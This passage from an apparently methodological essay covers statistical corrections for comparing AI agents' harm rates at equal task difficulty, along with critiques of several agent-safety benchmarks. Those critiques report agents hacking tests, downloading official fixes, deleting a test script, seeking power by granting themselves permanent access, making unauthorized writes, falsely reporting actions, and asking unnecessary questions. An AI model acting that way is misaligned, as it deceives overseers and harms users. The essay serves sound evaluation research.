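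If the harm curve bends, a straight-line regression can create new errors. For the curve 0.30(1−p)⁴, fitting a separate line to each model makes the weak model's harm appear to fall twice as fast as the strong model's, and the lines differ by 7.6 points at p = 0.1. The remedy is to add the expected value of p², and of higher powers if the data allow:

$$E[p^2 \mid c]=\frac{(a+c)(a+c+1)}{(a+b+K)(a+b+K+1)}$$

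Squaring the shrunken estimate does not give the same number, because it ignores the remaining uncertainty about p.

Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, warn that researchers often overlook a condition shrinkage depends on, which is that the amount of shrinkage must not predict the outcome once the true value is known. If every task has the same K, all of a model's tasks are shrunk by the same amount. But the condition fails if an evaluator gives extra rollouts to tasks involving payments and those tasks tempt agents more than others of equal difficulty. In one of their simulations, based on economic mobility data, regression on shrunken estimates had about 78 times the mean squared error of an older correction.

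That older correction divides the slope by the reliability of the measurements. In the example, regressing harm on the observed solve rate within each model gives a slope of −0.208. The reliability is 0.83, so the corrected slope is −0.25. The models' average solve rates differ by 0.5, so difficulty accounts for 12.5 points of harm, which is the whole raw gap. This method works without assuming a shape for the prior, but it requires unbiased solve rates, so an evaluator with a two-stage design should use only the first-stage rollouts.

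### Weighting tasks by their chance of belonging to a stratum

Some evaluators will still want to report a harm rate for each stratum. For tasks near the edge of a stratum, Chakma and colleagues recommend reporting how uncertain the placement is instead of assigning a fixed label. Each task's beta distribution gives the probability that it belongs in each stratum. In the example, a task that the weak model solved once in five attempts has a 56% chance of belonging in the low stratum, compared with 35% for a task that the strong model solved once in five.

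Averaging harm over all tasks, weighting each by its chance of belonging to the stratum, barely improves the estimates for the low and high strata and makes the middle one worse. Among tasks with the same solve record, those that truly belong in the low stratum have more harm than the others, but the weighted average assigns them all the same harm rate.

A better method uses the probabilities in a regression. The expected harm rate of a task with c successes is

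$$P(\text{low}\mid c)\,h_{low}+P(\text{mid}\mid c)\,h_{mid}+P(\text{high}\mid c)\,h_{high}$$

For each model, the evaluator finds the three harm rates that best fit this equation across all tasks. The table shows the false gap that remains with each method, measured as the weak model's harm rate minus the strong model's.

| Stratum | Sorted by observed rate | Weighted average | Regression on probabilities | p known exactly |
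|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.2 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| High | 3.2 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

Chen, Gu and Kwon prove that a regression of this kind recovers the right coefficient if the prior is correct and the outcome depends only on whether the true value is above or below the threshold. In the example, harm also changes within each stratum, so about half a point remains.

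Chen, Gu and Kwon show that, without a correct prior, sharp thresholds make the required sample size grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks, because noisy data contain little information about which side of a threshold a value lies on. A smooth harm curve is easier to estimate than three harm rates separated by sharp thresholds.

### A joint model of solves and harm

A joint model estimates that curve directly, without strata. For task i attempted by model m, let c_i be the number of solves in K_i rollouts and g_i the number of harmful rollouts among R_i separate ones:

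$$c_i\sim\text{Binomial}(K_i,\,p_i)\qquad g_i\sim\text{Binomial}(R_i,\,h_i)$$

$$p_i\sim\text{Beta}(a_m,\,b_m)$$

$$\log\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}=\alpha_m+\beta p_i+\gamma p_i^2+u_i$$

The first line describes the counts, and the second gives each model its own distribution of difficulty. In the third, β and γ set the shape of the harm curve for both models, and α_m raises or lowers the curve for each one. The corrected gap is the difference between the two models' values of α. The term u_i, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero, lets some tasks elicit more harm than others of equal difficulty. Leaving it out makes the intervals too narrow.

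Standard Bayesian software can fit these equations, averaging over all plausible values of p for each task. The results are easiest to read as each AI model's harm rate at a few fixed values of p, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because the same difference in α can produce different percentage-point gaps in harm at different values of p. If the same rollouts supply both solves and harm, the statistical model needs four possible outcomes for each rollout (solved or not, with or without harm).

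Theoretical work supports estimating solve and harm probabilities together. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of two diseases observed in people with many different genotypes. There may be too few people of each genotype to measure its risks, but with enough genotypes, researchers can still learn how the two risks vary together. For an AI agent, each task corresponds to a genotype, and solving and harm correspond to the two diseases.

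The main danger of a joint model is that a wrong assumption in one part can distort another. This model uses harm counts to help estimate p, so a harm curve with the wrong shape can move the estimated solve probabilities away from the values the solve counts support. A simple test is to fit the distribution of p to the solve counts alone and check that it is close to the distribution from the joint fit. The evaluator should also let the curve's shape differ between AI models, since one may overstep mainly on hard tasks and another mainly on easy ones.

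### Borrowing strength from other models

With only four or five rollouts per task, other agents' results on the same tasks can sharpen the estimates. Item response models, which come from educational testing, do this by separating ability from difficulty. The simplest is the *Rasch model*, in which agent m solves task j with probability

$$p_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where θ_m is the agent's ability and b_j is the task's difficulty. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, note that this is one particular way of specifying how solve probabilities vary across a benchmark.

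*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair vulnerabilities planted in real software. Eleven agents attempted each task four times, so each difficulty estimate uses 44 attempts instead of four. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the four strongest agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. For 66 of the tasks, the model predicts that the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of success.

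The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent, which is not true of CWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 64.2%, so the model gives them nearly the same chance of solving each task. Yet Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. If their solve probabilities were equal on every task, chance would produce only about 10 such tasks in each direction, according to a beta distribution fitted to their results.

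Some of the disagreement may come from refusals, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure when the provider's safety filter blocks it. Whatever its cause, the disagreement matters for a harm comparison because, if most agents solve a task that Astra always fails, the Rasch model still gives Astra a fair chance of solving it. Any harm Astra does on that task would then count as harm on a manageable task.

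The remedy is to add a term for each pairing of agent and task:

$$\log\frac{p_{mj}}{1-p_{mj}}=\theta_m-b_j+v_{mj}$$

The more the v terms vary, the more the estimate for a task relies on the agent's own rollouts rather than on other agents' results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes such terms for models, harnesses and tasks in an analysis of 22 benchmarks. Its data contain few repeated runs of the same model, harness and task, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of a particular combination of the three from chance, but an evaluator with several rollouts per task can.

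Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% probability that changing the harness alters which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. Evaluators should therefore borrow difficulty estimates only from runs in the same harness. The agents must also share tasks, because ability estimates are comparable only when models have enough benchmarks in common, as *Messier* (2026) points out for a collection of agent results.

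Another common extension lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. It gave no improvement on *HoF-Bench*, so the pairing terms are a better use of the data. After fitting any of these models, the evaluator can group tasks by predicted p and compare the predictions with each agent's solve rate on held-out rollouts.

### Simulation-extrapolation

In *simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX), the evaluator deliberately adds noise to the solve estimates, records how the gap between models grows, and extends the trend back to zero noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator adds noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the original error, repeats the analysis about 100 times at each level, and fits a curve to the averages.

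*Measurement errors in control risk regression* notes that SIMEX works for any kind of error that a computer can simulate. For solve rates, the evaluator can simulate extra error by discarding rollouts at random. Keeping 10 rollouts out of 20 doubles the variance of the observed rate, and keeping five quadruples it. The table shows the gaps for the invented pair of models and the result of extending a quadratic curve in 1/K to 1/K = 0.

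| Rollouts kept | Gap, low stratum (points) | Gap, middle stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Extrapolated to no noise | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| p known exactly | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The extrapolation removes the part of the gap caused by noise but not the part caused by the width of the strata. The numbers of rollouts should again be multiples of five, because with three rollouts the low stratum's gap is 3.1 points, slightly less than with five, and including that point would distort the curve.

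An evaluator who has only five rollouts can apply the method to the gap at equal observed solve rates. The gap is 2.1 points with five rollouts, 3.1 with three and 4.2 with two, and extrapolating from these with a quadratic curve reduces it to 0.2. But the calculation multiplies the five-rollout gap by about four and subtracts a similar multiple of the three-rollout gap, which greatly magnifies sampling error in a small study.

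Real data also lack the smooth curve of this example, and SIMEX often corrects too little. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations, its median bias was −19.0%, compared with 0.8% for the method that divides the slope by the reliability. The 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with SIMEX and 95% with the other method. SIMEX is therefore most useful as a check on another method, or for a complicated analysis with no simple correction formula.

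### When a beta distribution fits badly

Shrinkage, membership probabilities and the joint model all depend on the assumed distribution of p. Suppose 10% of the tasks are impossible because they are broken, and an agent solves each of the others 90% of the time. A task solved in three of five attempts can't be broken, so its p is 0.9. Assuming a beta distribution with the same mean and ICC gives an estimate of 0.64 instead, because a beta distribution can't represent a group of impossible tasks separate from the rest.

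Benchmarks differ in how their solve probabilities are distributed. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems. Their fitted beta parameters were far below 1, where they found the fit to be sensitive. When Zhang, Cai and Chen took 50 samples per question on tests of reasoning and instruction following, solve probabilities instead spread across the whole range.

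A nonparametric estimate avoids choosing a shape. The evaluator lists possible values of p, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and finds the share of tasks at each value that makes the observed counts most likely:

$$\hat F=\arg\max_F\sum_i\log\int_0^1\binom{K}{c_i}p^{c_i}(1-p)^{K-c_i}\,dF(p)$$

This is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator that Chakma and colleagues used. It is quick to compute because the problem is convex. The fitted shares replace the beta prior in all the earlier formulas.

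*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this improves on the raw solve rates. With few rollouts per task (K) and very many tasks, the error in the estimated distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the error in the distribution of observed rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Going from five rollouts to 20 therefore cuts the error by about three-quarters for the estimated distribution, but only by half for the observed rates.

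The estimate can still mislead because different distributions of p can fit the counts equally well, yet they may imply different numbers of tasks on each side of 0.2. It is therefore sensible to repeat the correction with a beta prior and a nonparametric one and report both gaps. With enough tasks, the evaluator can also directly estimate the expected p of tasks the weak model solved in two of five attempts, without a prior, by averaging its held-out solve rates on those tasks. The average should be close to 0.375 if the beta distribution fits.

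### Intervals for the corrected gap

An interval for the corrected gap has to allow for the choice of tasks, chance within tasks and uncertainty in the prior. Bootstrapping covers all three:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. Keep all the rollouts of each drawn task together, including both models' rollouts if they attempted the same tasks.
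2. Estimate each model's prior again from this sample.
3. Repeat the whole correction and record the gap.
4. After at least 1,000 repeats, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Intervals for a model's score can be much too narrow if they treat every rollout as independent. In Zhou, Wen and colleagues' data, such intervals were typically half as wide as they should be for generalizing to new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

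They resampled problems and then runs within each problem, which suits an average score. For the corrections here, resampling rollouts within a task creates duplicates that always agree, and this inflates the ICC. With five rollouts and a true ICC of 0.5, the resampled data would show an ICC of 0.6. Shrinkage based on that value is too weak and leaves 0.7 points of false gap in the example. Resampling whole tasks already captures the chance variation within them.

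Estimating the prior again in every repeat matters for the same reason. When Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of the problems, their estimate differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average. An interval that treats the prior as known leaves out this error.

### When rollouts in a session share their luck

Every correction so far assumes that rollouts of the same task are independent given p. If their outcomes are positively correlated, the solve counts are overdispersed, and the evaluator mistakes the extra noise for real differences between tasks and shrinks the estimates too little.

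If two rollouts in the same session have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what p explains, the false gap in the five-rollout example rises from 2.1 points to 2.7 before correction. The estimated ICC is 0.55 instead of 0.50, and shrinkage based on it leaves a false gap of 1.1 points.

Running each task in two sessions solves this problem. The evaluator then estimates the ICC only from pairs of rollouts in different sessions, and splits the rollouts by session instead of at random for the split-half check. Adding an overdispersion term, as Buran and Čadek do, helps only if the data include more than one session per task, because the effect of a hard task can't be separated from the effect of a bad session when there is only one.

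### When no correction helps

With a single rollout per task, no method can estimate the spread of p. If the weak model solves 25% of its tasks, its p might be 0.25 on all of them, or it might be 1 on a quarter of them and 0 on the rest. Both possibilities predict the same data. If both models always solve some tasks and never solve the others, one rollout sorts every task correctly and noise creates no false gap. If each model's p is constant across its tasks, one rollout carries no information about difficulty, and the whole raw gap of 12.5 points remains.

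Tian and colleagues prove that K trials per item reveal only the first K moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^K. One trial therefore gives only the mean, while a second adds the spread. In their example, many coins are flipped twice each, and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half once each way. Nearly all the coins must then be fair, because biased ones would give more matching pairs. An evaluator with one original rollout per task can still make a correction if the harm rollouts were run under the same settings and their solves were recorded, because they supply the second trial.

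The other problem no correction can solve is having too few tasks in a stratum. With 200 tasks in the example, about 30 are labeled low for the strong model after five rollouts, but its membership probabilities for that stratum add up to only 19. At a harm rate of 25%, with five harm rollouts per task and an ICC for harm of 0.3, 19 tasks give a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. A joint model may give a narrower interval, but only by assuming the harm curve keeps the same shape where the strong model has almost no tasks. If one model has only a handful of tasks in a stratum, the evaluator should find more tasks of that difficulty or leave the stratum out of the comparison.

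## Judging a published comparison

Published studies usually measure difficulty in a cheaper way than by estimating solve probabilities. They may use the size of a puzzle, a benchmark score or the length of a run. A reader can put five questions to such a study:

- Does the measure capture how hard the task is for each model, or only how hard it looks to the designers?
- Did the same runs supply both the difficulty measure and the harm counts?
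- How many runs lie behind each number?
- Can harm, refusal or caution change the difficulty score?
- How large a gap would the study have found if the models behaved identically?

### Difficulty levels chosen by the designers

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests agents on puzzle games in which they can open files. Some files contain a planted way to cheat, such as the solution or source code with an exploitable bug, and a program records each use. To vary difficulty, the researchers cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models played ten games at each of five difficulty levels of each puzzle. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

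The designers set each game's difficulty level, so chance cannot put a game in the wrong level. Each model also has the same kinds of cheat available at every level, so the rise in cheating within a model is good evidence that difficulty encourages cheating. Game length may confound the Tower of Hanoi results, because the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 127, which gives the agent more turns to look around. It cannot explain the Wordle results, because the harder versions are shorter.

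Comparisons between models at the same level are much weaker. Five disks may be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another, and the paper does not report win rates by level. Since hacking rises with difficulty, a weak model will tend to hack more often than a strong one at every level, even if the two hack equally often at equal solve probability. Ten games is also a very small sample. Three hacks in ten games give a 95% interval of 11% to 60%, and the difference between three in ten and seven in ten is not statistically significant.

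The benchmark's leaderboard measures ability by the share of games won among those without a hack. Grok 4.1 Fast hacked in 56.3% of its trajectories (sets of three games) when a solution file was available, and won 66% of the games in which it did not hack. GPT-5.4 never hacked in that setting and won 60%. If Grok hacks mostly when a game is going badly, its 66% excludes many of its hardest games and overstates its ability.

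Running at least twenty of the same games per level without the planted cheats would show roughly how often each model wins at each level. The evaluator could then compare the models at the levels where each wins about half its games, even if that means four guesses for one model and three for another.

*BAITBENCH* varied the size of the dataset in its machine-learning tasks, with ten repeats per setting. The cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers attribute the drop to an honest signal that is easier to find in more data, though one of the three kinds of task did not follow the pattern. The study also shows that a model can have a low cheating rate because it is often inactive. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 20.8% of runs, far below GPT-5.4's 50.0%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs had no logged experiments. Among runs with at least one experiment, its rate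 was 46.8%.

*SpecBench* measures hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rate on visible tests of single features and its pass rate on hidden tests that combine them. This gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Some of that growth may be honest failure on harder tasks, since an agent can build each feature correctly and still make mistakes in combining them. If so, weak models will look more dishonest on long tasks than they are. Reading a sample of the failing code would show how much of the gap comes from deliberate shortcuts.

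### Models with similar overall success rates

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks built from 47 templates. Eleven models attempted every task once. The models met the user's goal in 85.6% to 95.5% of runs, but their rates of unauthorized writes, such as replying to the wrong person, ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. The paper describes this as a 4.7-fold difference at comparable goal rates.

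The goal rates are less informative than they look because 45 of the tasks have no goal condition, so the scoring program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. In these tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contains two. The agent should ask which one, and any write it makes before asking counts as a violation. The published rates are detailed enough to separate these tasks from the rest, as the table does for six of the models.

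| Model | Goal met, all tasks (%) | Goal met, clear tasks (%) | Unauthorized writes, ambiguous tasks (%) | Unauthorized writes, clear tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 62.2 | 12.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 37.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 94.2 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 26.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 81.4 | 20.0 | 1.3 |

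The 45 automatic passes make the models look more alike in ability, with goal rates spanning 9.9 points instead of 12.8. They also inflate the share of successful runs that contain an unauthorized write, which the paper reports as 12.8% across all tasks but 4.1% on the clear ones. The differences in conduct do not depend on the ambiguous tasks. On the clear tasks alone, the models' rates of unauthorized writes range from 1.3% to 16.0%, a larger ratio than across all tasks.

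A goal rate also doesn't show why a model fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each missed the goal on 29 clear tasks. Gemini stopped to ask an unnecessary question on 27 of its 29, while MiniMax made an unauthorized write on 13 of its 29. When Gemini did not stop to ask, it succeeded 127 times out of 129, so its low goal rate reflects caution and should not be taken as a sign that the model is weak.

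DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 are the best-matched pair, with goal rates of 84.0% and 84.6% on clear tasks. But equal averages rule out an effect of difficulty only if the harm curve is a straight line. Suppose harm is proportional to p(1−p), so that it peaks on tasks the agent solves half the time. A model's overall harm rate is then proportional to

$$\mu(1-\mu)(1-\text{ICC})$$

where μ is its average solve probability. Two models with the same μ but ICCs of 0.12 and 0.75, the range found on the banking tasks, would differ 3.5-fold in harm while behaving identically at every p. DeepSeek made unauthorized writes on 20 clear tasks and GPT-5.4 on three, a 6.7-fold difference. With only three cases for GPT-5.4, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 2 to 22, so a difference in spread could account for much of it.

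A real difference in conduct still seems the better explanation. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. If repeated runs then always gave the same result, every p would be 0 or 1, and equal goal rates would mean equal difficulty. But some randomness usually remains at that setting, and one run per task isn't enough to measure it. The paper's intervals correctly allow for related tasks by resampling templates, but they leave out run-to-run variation, as the paper acknowledges. Five more runs of each task would provide estimates of both the spread of p and the variation between runs.

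Matching models by general test scores is even less precise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared scores on knowledge and science exams with measures of misalignment. The correlation was −0.45 for the original 21 models and 0.07 for 19 newer ones. Models with similar exam scores differed in safety, but difficulty may explain part of those differences, because an exam score is a poor measure of how hard a particular agent task is for a model.

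*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) plots hacking against accuracy on 154 hard programming problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more accurate ones hacked less. The comparison favors stronger models, because fewer of the problems are hard for them. Gabor and colleagues recognize this and warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. An evaluator could test this by giving the stronger models problems that they solve as rarely as the weaker models solved these.

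### Difficulty inferred from the spread of rewards

*Coding or Cheating?* took its 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Agents worked in a locked-down copy of each project with no network access. The researchers counted attempts to find the existing fix as cheating, such as searching the project's later history or scanning the disk for a newer copy. They ran each model three times per task and measured a task's difficulty by the standard deviation of its rewards over repeated rollouts. The standard deviation was 0.642 for correcting an email address in a copyright header, and none of the eight models tried to cheat on that task. It was 1.025 for fixing a check in LLVM's debugging code, where seven of the eight tried to cheat.

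The paper calls tasks with a larger spread harder, but the spread on a pass-or-fail task is largest when the agent solves it half the time. The standard deviation is 0.4 whether the agent solves the task 20% or 80% of the time, and zero if the agent never solves it. The result therefore suggests more cheating on tasks with solve rates near 50%, and provides no evidence about tasks the agent can't solve.

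The paper doesn't explain how it scaled the rewards, which cannot be plain zeros and ones because the standard deviation of three such results is at most 0.58. It also doesn't say which models produced the spread, or whether the spread came from the same runs in which it counted cheating. If it did, the link between spread and cheating may be partly artificial, because an agent that abandons honest work in some runs to look for the fix will have more variable rewards and more attempts to cheat. If the rewards came from other models, the spread may not reflect difficulty well for the models tested, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

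Differences between the models are even harder to interpret. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash attempted to cheat on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Kimi's one case was a build problem. All eight models inspected installed packages on that task, which the researchers consider more like ordinary engineering than cheating. Kimi may have shown restraint under pressure, found the tasks easier or given up sooner. Measuring each model's solve rate on each task in new runs would help to separate these explanations. The researchers have published their traces, so anyone can already count the cheating attempts in each run and check whether most of them occur in long runs.

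### Difficulty inferred from the runs under judgment

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for power-seeking in agents that maintain a Linux server. An agent might, for example, give itself permanent access while configuring a login service. They measured difficulty by the number of turns an agent took. Power-seeking appeared in 8.7% of runs of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of runs of five turns or fewer.

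This comparison uses the same runs to measure difficulty, in turns, and harm, and power-seeking adds turns to a run. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its assigned task and then started the next one without being asked, which made the run longer and could lead the judge to flag it. Longer runs also contain more actions that the judge could flag. Both effects exaggerate the link between difficulty and harm.

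Azarm and colleagues also ran a regression that compares only runs of the same task, and the link remained. This rules out the explanation that some tasks are both long and tempting. But the regression also removes each task's overall difficulty, so the remaining link is mostly between long runs and harm. The number of turns also depends on how persistent the model is. Grok 4 Fast gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, so its failures on them look like easy runs.

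The study already contains the data for a better estimate of difficulty. Each model attempted each of the same ten tasks 40 times, ten times under each of four sets of instructions, and automatic tests checked the results. For each run, the researchers could estimate the task's difficulty from the model's completion rate in its other nine runs of that task under the same instructions. They would first have to exclude passes obtained by cheating, since GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with one task. Estimating difficulty this way would remove the circularity, although ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

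### Studies that come close

No preprint posted by early December 2026 appears to group tasks by each model's own solve rate and then compare harm rates within each group. Unpublished work at AI companies may do so. Several studies have some of the necessary parts.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) used a language model to classify the failures in 648 pairs of model and task in which the model failed all three trials. In 2.5% of the pairs, the main problem was that the agent reported an action it had not carried out. The study did not classify conduct on easier tasks, so it cannot show whether false reports are more common on hard ones. Three failures in a row are also compatible with a solve probability as high as 0.63.

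*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sampled several answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and called a question solvable if more than half were right. In 20% of all cases, the model answered a question it could not reliably solve, and in 3.4% it refused one it could. The paper compares cases by the model's own solve rate, but it covers only one model and measures overconfidence rather than harm.

For each model, Lia and Dipta selected tasks that it had solved in a hazard-free version. With all the hazards present, the models solved an average of only 51% of their selected tasks. Regression to the mean could explain some of that drop, but their other results show that it is not the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the hazard-free versions in a single attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones in the best of four attempts. Lia and Dipta do not report a harm rate for each group of tasks.

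*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has the most promising data for a new analysis. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues ran three models three times on each of 413 coding tasks, with and without an instruction to work out the solution independently. Under the ordinary prompt with network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved the task in 89.6% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, but in 72.1% of all runs it did so using an exploit, such as downloading the official fix. Sorting tasks by that solve rate would therefore largely sort them by how easy they are to cheat on.

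With the added instruction, exploit-assisted solves fell to 5.7% of runs and the solve rate fell to 76.9%. The solve rates from those runs could be used to group tasks into difficulty strata, with harm rates taken from the runs under the ordinary prompt. The solve rates would be approximate because the two sets of runs had different instructions.

Three runs per task would be enough to sort tasks by difficulty on only one of the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen succeeded in 76.9% of single attempts and solved 80.7% of tasks at least once in three. A beta distribution of per-task solve rates that matches those figures has an ICC of about 0.86. On DeepSWE, the figures are 59.9% and 81.4% and the ICC is about 0.39, so chance would put many tasks in the wrong stratum.

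### A simulation in which the models do not differ

Nguyen gives a small example of the reasoning a harm comparison needs. The original coding agent had never solved 83 of the tasks. Two modified versions solved seven of them, in 10 of 664 runs. Nguyen did not attribute these solves to the modifications, because chance alone would produce a few.

For a comparison of harm rates, a simulation can show what chance and imperfect sorting would produce:

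1. Estimate each model's distribution of solve probabilities from its solve counts.
2. Fit a single harm curve to both models' data. Use solve estimates corrected for noise, because raw solve rates flatten the curve and make the simulated gaps too small.
3. Draw a solve probability for each task in the study, and simulate the solve and harm rollouts with both models on that one curve. Let some tasks elicit more harm than others of equal difficulty, as real tasks do.
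4. Apply the study's own analysis to the simulated data and record the gap in each stratum.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, then try other plausible harm curves.

If the study used the same rollouts to sort tasks and to measure harm, the simulation must do the same, with separate harm rates for successful and failed rollouts.

Suppose a study uses 200 tasks to compare the invented models that solve 25% and 75% of rollouts, with five rollouts to set the strata and five to measure harm. If the ICC for harm is 0.3 and there is no real difference in harm, the simulated gap in the low stratum should average 3.2 points, with the weak model looking worse, and 95% of the gaps should fall between about −8 and 15 points. A published gap of 6 points would then be no evidence of a real difference, while a gap of 20 points would be hard to explain without one. Adding a real difference of, for example,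 5 points to the simulation shows whether the study was large enough to detect it.

Simulated data with a known answer can also expose errors in a formula. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs of a task. Its original formula divided one estimate of the variance by another that was smaller by a factor of (K−1)/K. As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero, and an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time.

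Four readers noticed the error, and Princeton University replaced the formula with (2p̂−1)², where p̂ is the observed solve rate. The new score is correct for the runs that took place, but it overstates how consistent future runs will be. With five runs per task, an agent with a true solve probability of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average, although its long-run score would be 0.

### A reporting checklist

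A paper that compares harm rates at equal difficulty should report the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | K for setting the strata and the number used to measure harm, for each model, with any exclusions |
| Solve criterion | How the study scored exploits, refusals, unnecessary questions and timeouts, and how many tasks would change stratum under other rules |
| Edges | The cuts in solve probability, when the researchers chose them, and each model's number of tasks in each stratum |
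| Separate rollouts | Whether the harm rates come from rollouts that did not set the strata |
| Split-half solve rates | Each model's solve rate in each stratum, measured on rollouts that did not set the strata |
| Intervals | Intervals for the gaps between models, from resampling whole tasks or groups of related tasks |
| No-difference simulation | The average gap and the 95% range when both models follow the same harm curve |

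The researchers should also publish one row of data per rollout, giving the model, task, session, outcome and any harm. Readers can then redo the sorting with different cutoffs or another solve criterion without running new rollouts.
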